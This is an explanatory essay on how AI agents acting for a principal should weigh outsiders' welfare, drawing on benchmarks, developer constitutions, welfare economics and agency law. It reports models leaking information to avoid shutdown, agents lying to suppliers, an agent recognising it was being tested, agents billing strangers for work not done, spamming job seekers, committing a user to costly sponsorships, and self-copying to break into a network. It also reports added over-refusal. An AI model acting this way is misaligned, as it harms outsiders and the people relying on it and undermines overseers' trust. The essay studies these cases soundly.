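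PrincipalBench can't show whether an agent considers outsiders, because the other party's losses don't affect the score. Only the cases about confidences protect anyone except the principal. Suppose the car's seller had also told the agent to keep quiet about faulty brakes. Warning the buyer would be scored as a leak. Loyalty doesn't have to include lying, and one of the seven rules is to be firm without making things up. But an agent could still get a perfect score while letting the buyer drive away in a dangerous car. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate bills and handle complaints by phone, so the company has a commercial interest in loyal agents.

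### What developers tell their models about outsiders

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. The version published in January 2026 says Claude should still care about the wellbeing of people it deals with but doesn't act for. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. Opus 5.5 violated this standard when it made up the price of a soda.

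In the 2025 versions of its equivalent, the Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to take great care to avoid unintended side effects, especially those that a principal would probably disapprove of. This wording protects outsiders less than Anthropic's does when the principal doesn't mind their losses, although other rules in the Model Spec forbid some harms whatever the principal wants. Neither document gives a numerical weight for an outsider's losses.

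Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, tested two ways of applying Claude's constitution to small models from other developers. One was to put a summary of the constitution in the prompt. The other was to train small add-on modules on about 18,000 stories and advice conversations, written by Claude Opus 5, in which an AI acts on the constitution's principles. For comparison, they trained other modules on similar documents about careful work with no ethical content.

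In one set of tests, a model had access to email and could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid being shut down. The modules trained on the constitution almost eliminated leaking, and the summary in the prompt also reduced it more than an ordinary safety prompt did. In separate automated audits of misaligned behaviour, the trained modules had a significant effect but the summary did not. Some of the modules also raised the rate at which models refused harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points.

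Training on examples therefore seems to work better than a written reminder, at least for small models. These tests don't show how closely Claude itself follows the constitution, though Anthropic's own audits address part of that question. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Anthropic reported when it released Opus 5 in July 2026 that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Five days later, Andon Labs published results from the contest in which Opus 5 lied to suppliers about competing offers and ignored complaints that deserved refunds.

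Both findings can be correct. A model may rarely deceive people across a broad set of test conversations and still deceive them when its only goal is to make money. The second finding is more relevant to a firm that wants to put such an agent in charge of purchasing.

### Do tests predict what agents do in real work?

None of these experiments tested the same models in both a points game and a real job, so the evidence on whether games predict real conduct is indirect, and it is discouraging. The models' slider scores didn't predict their play in the Centipede Game, which is also played for points. In the software experiments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did the fewest favours of the four models in the artificial projects and the most in the real ones. If results change that much between two software tests, a points game is unlikely to predict how an agent will treat a supplier.

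Models may also behave differently because they suspect they are being tested. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details from the paper describing it. The model suspected a set-up when a supplier went bankrupt, and it took customers' complaints for test questions. It was partly right, since the test does include suppliers that cheat or go out of business. It placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and finished twelfth.

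In this case, suspicion made the agent timid, but it could also make an agent more or less honest. An agent that expects to be graded has a reason to behave well, while one that believes its suppliers are imaginary may see no harm in lying to them. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs' Petersson thinks it isn't safe to dismiss bad behaviour in a simulation. People can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models can.

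Experiments with real money avoid part of this problem, because the people affected are real whatever the agent believes. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. Over 72 hours they earned nothing. Email providers blocked the agent running on Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, so it switched to invoices and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices at once. Another agent, running on Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam.

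These two agents imposed costs on real strangers, but they were the worst cases. Almost all the agents spent most of their time idle, and one chose to sleep for more than 40 hours in a row. The instruction also set no limits on how the agents could make money.

Andon Labs did set limits in a similar experiment that began on 30 November 2026. Three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) lists the rules, which included no unsolicited messages to strangers, easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. The rule against unsolicited messages would have prohibited the spam to job seekers.

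All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. The businesses made 12 sales in total, 11 by Claude Fable 5.2 and one by Gemini 4 Neon. With so few customers, the experiment gives little evidence of how these agents would treat people once their businesses were making money.

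## How much should the welfare of others count against the task?

An agent can be honest, obey the law and still leave somebody worse off. Suppose Nadia asks her agent to book a doctor's appointment for her stiff knee, and the clinic has one slot left before the weekend. The agent can see the symptoms but not the names of the other patients on the waiting list, and one of them, Tom, has a severe earache. Whoever misses the slot has to wait until Monday, which would cause Nadia 2 points of discomfort and Tom 9, if a point means the same for both.

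Economists, lawyers and AI researchers have given four main answers to cases like this. The agent could give everyone equal weight, favour Nadia within legal limits, follow the norms of its role, or follow a rule that both patients could accept.

### Equal weight for everyone

With a caring weight of 1, the agent leaves the slot to Tom, because 9 is more than 2. The best-known argument for adding up welfare in this way rests on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, started from premises that look modest:

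- Each person ranks all options, including gambles, consistently enough for expected-utility theory to apply. Every option then has a number, its utility, and the utility of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.
- The agent's own ranking meets the same conditions.
- If everybody is indifferent between two options, so is the agent.
- Everyone agrees on the probabilities.

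It follows, in the form that Mongin (1994) gives, that the agent's utility *u* must be

*u* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ + *b*

where *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the individuals' utilities, the *a*'s are fixed weights and *b* is a constant.

The proof uses the third premise to show that the agent's utility can depend only on the individuals' utilities. For each person and for the agent, the utility of a fifty-fifty gamble is midway between the utilities of its two outcomes. The function that turns the individuals' utilities into the agent's must therefore preserve midpoints, and only a weighted sum, possibly plus a constant, always does so.

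The theorem's premises allow the weights to be unequal, and some could even be zero or negative. The weights are all positive if the agent must also prefer any option that is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights. He reasoned that someone who had an equal chance of being any of the people affected would choose the option with the highest average utility.

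So the theorem supports the weighted sum that most designs use, but not any particular caring weight. An agent that gives Nadia a weight of 1 and Tom a weight of 0.2 meets every premise, and it takes the slot.

The utilities in the theorem describe how people choose between gambles, and the economist Amartya Sen objected that they may not measure welfare at all. *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark, 2005) explains that, on Sen's view, these utilities only rank options, while a sum needs numbers whose differences are meaningful. For example, suppose we could measure welfare directly, and both patients were so cautious about gambles that their utility was the square root of their welfare.

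| Patient | Welfare without the slot | Welfare with it | Gain in welfare | Gain in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 64 | 100 | **36** | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| Tom | 4 | 25 | 21 | 5 − 2 = **3** |

An agent that adds up welfare gives the slot to Nadia, and one that adds up utility gives it to Tom. Harsanyi's theorem is about utility, shown in the last column, while people who want to maximise welfare care about the column before it.

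John Broome calls this "the standard objection", according to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. One reply, in *Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, is that "well-being" never had a precise quantity of its own that utility could match or fail to match. On that view, the table's welfare columns don't represent real quantities. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, instead begin with somebody who already ranks risk-free outcomes by total welfare. If that person can extend the ranking to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions, the theorem's sum is a weighted version of that total. Because this argument starts from total welfare, it is more useful to people who already accept that standard than to people who doubt it.

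Neither reply shows how to compare Nadia's points with Tom's. Multiplying all of Tom's utilities by ten leaves his choices unchanged, as it did with Alice's losses in the garden, so "equal weight" has no meaning until someone chooses the scales. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept that some comparisons are easy, such as that one person's severe illness matters more than another's annoyance at wearing a mask. Comparing an earache with a stiff knee is probably easy too, but comparing two patients' vague back pain is not. People also can't always rank their own options, and when they can't, they have no utility function to add.

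Nadia's more practical complaint is that somebody on the list will nearly always need the slot more than she does. Patients who knew that agents gave way to the neediest would also have a reason to exaggerate. A supporter of equal weight can answer that it is a standard for judging the whole booking system, and that each agent need not apply it as a rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw the same distinction. If patients do better overall when each agent speaks for one patient and the clinic compares their cases, somebody who counts everyone equally should want loyal agents.

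### Loyalty within limits

The main legal duty of people who act on behalf of others, such as brokers and lawyers, is loyalty, which means putting the principal's interests first. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, conclude that developers should train AI agents to be loyal in the same way, except where that would break the law. Under this rule, Nadia's agent would take the slot, but it would not be allowed to invent an emergency, book under a false name or break into the clinic's system to cancel someone else's appointment.

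The case for loyalty is that Nadia can't spell out every wish in advance and can't see which options her agent turned down. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent sent to buy a record player for under $500. It finds two identical ones and buys the more expensive one because its seller has promised to help end cruelty to animals. The buyer gets what she asked for but pays more for a value she didn't choose. In another of their examples, the agent pays $450 instead of $425 because its platform has a deal with the seller. A buyer who sees only the receipt can't tell which of these reasons led her agent to pay more.

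The legal limit matters because a principal could otherwise use an agent to push harm onto outsiders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should refuse illegal acts even when those acts would serve their principals. They point out that a human agent remains personally bound by the law, so a principal can't escape it by sending somebody else. Nobody can fine or jail software, so designers have to build the refusal in.

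However, much harm is legal, especially harm that becomes serious only when many agents do the same thing. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that acts that are harmless when done by people can cause damage at an AI system's speed or scale. One patient can keep refreshing the clinic's booking page without bothering anyone, but ten thousand agents checking it every second would take each cancellation before anyone could call. The agents could do this without breaking any law, and patients without an agent would lose most.

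Defenders of loyalty can reply that the clinic should change its rules, for example by keeping some slots for callers. Riedl and Desai add a duty for agents to disclose that they are agents and whom they represent. Their example is bots that book restaurant tables and resell them. A restaurant that knows who is behind each booking can turn resellers away and still accept agents that represent real diners. But people usually make such rules only after someone has noticed the harm.

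The duty of loyalty also guards against agents who are tempted to help themselves, whereas Tom's problem is an agent that serves Nadia faithfully. Lawmakers designed the duty for human agents, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own.

### The norms of the role

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues doubt that an agent needs any common measure of welfare. They argue that people disagree about basic goals but live together anyway because they share norms, courts and other ways of settling conflicts. An agent should therefore learn what is appropriate in each situation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly want AI systems to meet the standards of their roles. A good assistant, for instance, promotes its user's interests but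 respects other people's values and may refuse to harm them.

At a restaurant the norm is first come, first served, so the agent takes the last table even if a stranger would enjoy the meal more. At a clinic, urgent patients go first, and a nurse or receptionist judges the urgency. Nadia's agent should describe her knee accurately, ask for the slot and accept the clinic's decision. The agent doesn't have to weigh her needs against Tom's, because the clinic does that and knows far more about both of them.

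That saving is the main attraction of following norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that no system could work out and optimise everybody's preferences, whereas following norms means learning a limited set of constraints. Language models have already learned many of these from text. Leibo and colleagues note that a model can distinguish a stray phone, which probably belongs to somebody, from a sweet wrapper, which probably doesn't, so a cleaning robot could be told to act as a human janitor would. But an agent may fail to apply a norm it has learned. Leibo and colleagues also write that the failures of such systems don't look like indifference to side effects, which now seems too hopeful given the coding agents described earlier that deleted data and opened private files to every user.

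Norms can also be unjust. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that people once considered slavery appropriate. They also cite research showing that women are asked more often than men to do thankless office work, and say yes more often. If a clinic's receptionists habitually took some patients' pain less seriously, an agent that deferred to them would go along with it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want standards that the people affected negotiate and that can be justified to each of them, rather than whatever is customary. But a standard that has to be justified to everyone affected is already close to an agreement. They add that pooling preferences doesn't remove prejudice, because if most of the people who rate a model's answers don't notice an insult to a minority, a model trained on their ratings will keep producing it.

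### Rules that the people affected could accept

*Contractualists* judge an act by whether it follows rules that the people affected would agree to under fair conditions. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents should approximate such agreements. One definition they suggest for the ideal agreement is the arrangement with the largest *Nash product*, which is calculated by multiplying together each person's gain compared with having no agreement.

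Nadia and Tom couldn't agree about this one slot because Nadia would only lose by giving way. But they might agree on a rule for many bookings. Suppose each is the urgent patient half the time, and the slot is worth 9 to the urgent patient and 2 to the other.

| Rule | Average benefit to each, per booking |
|---|---|
| First to book gets the slot, and each wins half the time | 2.75 |
| The more urgent patient gets the slot | 4.5 |

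Both gain 1.75 from the second rule, so the Nash product is about 3.1. Under that rule, Nadia's agent leaves the slot to Tom, and she can expect the same from his agent when she has earache.

The agreement fails if their health differs. If Nadia is the urgent patient only one time in ten, she averages 1.35 points when the first to book wins and 0.9 when urgency decides. She would refuse the urgency rule, although Tom would gain 3.95 points from it. Agreements made for mutual benefit protect people who have something to offer in return, and the sickest patients often have nothing to offer.

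Some contractualists avoid this by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject a rule, instead of whether everyone gains from it. Nadia's loss of 0.45 is a weak reason to reject a rule that gives Tom 3.95. But calling it weak requires comparing her welfare with his, and an agreement was appealing because it seemed to make such comparisons unnecessary.

Levine and colleagues also count the time and effort it takes to work out what people would agree to. If the slot were worth 8 points to one patient and 9 to the other, the urgency rule would give each of them an average of 4.5 points, compared with 4.25 under first come, first served. If comparing symptoms took time and trouble worth more than that quarter point to each patient, both would be better off with the simpler rule. An agent should therefore follow simple rules in ordinary cases and simulate a negotiation when the case is unusual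 or the stakes are high.

They tested this on four language models with 240 invented cases, such as whether an agent may open a colleague's protected file when the colleague can't be reached. In half the cases, following the rule and simulating a negotiation gave the same answer. In the other half, breaking the rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protected. Models told to apply rules did well on the first half and badly on the second. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect on both but wrote the most text, and models told to pick a method fell in between.

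Levine and colleagues wrote the cases themselves, though, and based the correct answers to the hard ones on the ideal agreement that the simulated negotiation was meant to find. The test therefore shows that models can carry out the method, but not that the method gives the right answers or that an agent with a task to finish would judge honestly whether a stranger would consent.

The next table applies all four answers to Nadia's case and two variations. In the second column, her need is almost as great as Tom's, and in the third, they both want the last table at a restaurant.

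| Answer | Clinic, 2 against 9 | Clinic, 8 against 9 | Restaurant, 2 against 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | Leave it | Leave it | Leave it |
| Loyalty within limits | Take it | Take it | Take it |
| Norms of the role | Let the clinic decide | Let the clinic decide | Take it |
| A rule both could accept | Leave it | Take it, if comparing costs too much | Take it, unless the agents can check how much each diner cares |

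### User, maker or state?

Whichever answer is best, somebody has to build it into the agent, and Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan showed why this is awkward in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016). In six online surveys, they asked 1,928 people in the United States about driverless cars that must kill either their passenger or some pedestrians. Of 182 people in the first survey, 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another survey, only 23% on average approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

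A car with a caring weight of *w* values each pedestrian's life at *w* times its passenger's, so it sacrifices the passenger to save *n* pedestrians only when *w* × *n* is above 1. Saving ten pedestrians requires a weight just over 0.1, while saving one requires a weight above 1. The 76% who favored sacrificing the passenger to save ten therefore weren't necessarily endorsing equal weight.

Even so, when people thought about buying a driverless car, they preferred one that would protect them. On a scale from 0 to 100, their median likelihood of buying one was 59 without regulation and 21 if the government required cars to minimise deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that such a law could increase deaths overall if it put people off buying cars that are safer than human drivers. The purchases were hypothetical, and the dilemma is very rare on real roads.

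Later studies support the moral judgement more than the buying preference. The Moral Machine, an online game by Awad and colleagues (2018), collected about 40 million decisions from around the world, and players generally chose to save more lives. The players were self-selected and weren't asked what they would buy. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) asked some participants to imagine having an equal chance of being each person in the dilemma, much as Harsanyi had proposed, and this made them more favourable to cars that save the larger number.

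People can be more generous when the stakes are ordinary. *Human cooperation when acting through autonomous machines* (Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch, 2019) reports experiments in which 1,225 participants chose between their own comfort and a shared benefit, such as whether to run a car's air conditioning despite the harm to the environment. Those who programmed the car in advance cooperated more than those who decided as if they were driving, apparently because they thought less about the immediate reward. In earlier experiments by the same researchers, people also made fairer offers in the ultimatum game when an agent represented them. Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) similarly found, in a different game, that groups reached a shared target more often when they delegated their choices to artificial agents.

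Delegation had the opposite effect in a set of experiments by Köbis and colleagues (2025), in which participants earned more by reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they instead set a machine's general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, fewer than one in five were honest. This may be because setting a goal lets people leave the effects on others to the machine, whereas they would have to think about those effects themselves if they programmed a particular choice. Most people instruct language-model agents by giving them goals, as Nadia did.

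If users set the weight an agent gives to others' welfare, each has a reason to set it low. If makers set it, they can choose a considerate default for millions of people, but they also want to sell the product. Riedl and Desai point out that OpenAI's rules rank the platform's and developer's instructions above the user's, so the firm that deploys an agent could change whose interests it favors without the user knowing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fear that powerful AI could impose its creators' values on everyone else.

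A government can bind everyone at once, which would help where a mixture of considerate and selfish cars does more harm than selfish cars alone, and where people exploit cautious cars. The public could also vote on the weights, though voters might exaggerate how strongly they feel. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified model of people's preferences that a separate vote on each kind of decision removes the incentive to exaggerate, because only the direction of a vote counts. But Tom's 9 points then count no more than Nadia's 2. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group, so a government could set the limits and let others choose the weights.

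### Making the principal pay

A government could also leave agents selfish and make their principals pay for the harm. Suppose an action saves a firm £60 and costs a stranger £100. If the firm always has to pay damages, it has no reason to go ahead. If the stranger can prove who was responsible in only one case in four, the firm expects to pay £25, and its agent behaves as if it had a caring weight of 0.25. To raise that weight to 1, a court would have to award £400, which is the harm divided by the chance of having to pay.

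Agency law already holds principals responsible for much of what their agents do. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that otherwise a principal could keep the profitable contracts and disown the bad ones, and nobody would risk dealing with an agent.

AI agents make it harder to decide what the principal authorised. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, discusses Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao wants courts to read the log of the exchange between user and agent to find where the agent departed from its task. If the user directed each step, the agent was just a tool. If it changed its own goals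 without checking, the maker may be liable for a defective product. A Californian law, AB 316, stops makers and users from escaping liability merely because the AI acted autonomously, but it doesn't settle how to divide liability between them.

None of this helps Tom, because taking the last appointment isn't a legal wrong. A charge can cover lawful harm, as the toll on the short cut did. The clinic could charge £20 for any urgent slot that a patient uses for a minor complaint. But if it can't check complaints, it has to charge everybody, and £20 may deter a poor patient with earache before it deters a rich one with a stiff knee. The clinic would have to adjust the fee for income, which again means judging what £20 is worth to different people.

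### Which agent did it?

Liability works only if the victim can find out whose agent caused the harm. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household that asks its agent to speed up the internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults models from other companies and brings in cheap helpers that no longer exist by the time anyone investigates. Three months later, the FBI calls because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. Each surviving system says it followed instructions.

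Arbel and colleagues distinguish linking every action to a human who can be held responsible from telling the agents apart, so that a penalty falls on the one that misbehaved. They propose "A-corps", companies that AI agents run and identifiable people own. An A-corp would need a secure digital certificate to sign contracts or spend money, which would make its actions traceable. Agents that needed the A-corp's money and computing power for their goals would avoid harm for which it would have to pay damages. This protection is weaker if the A-corp owns very little, since a company with £1,000 can lose no more to a £1 million claim than to one for £1,000. Compulsory insurance could help.

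Outsiders also need a way to complain. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Of these, 40 clearly showed how agents use tools and 37 clearly showed how their actions are monitored. Two clearly showed ways to repair a mistake, and one clearly showed a way for people to challenge an action. These counts don't show how many working systems lack ways to repair mistakes or challenge actions, because Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail and companies may have procedures that they don't publish.

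Governments have done little to fill the gap. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, found only one official framework written specifically for AI agents, which Singapore released in January 2026. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. The operator may have a complete record, but the passenger has no notice, no reference number and nobody to ask for the seat back.
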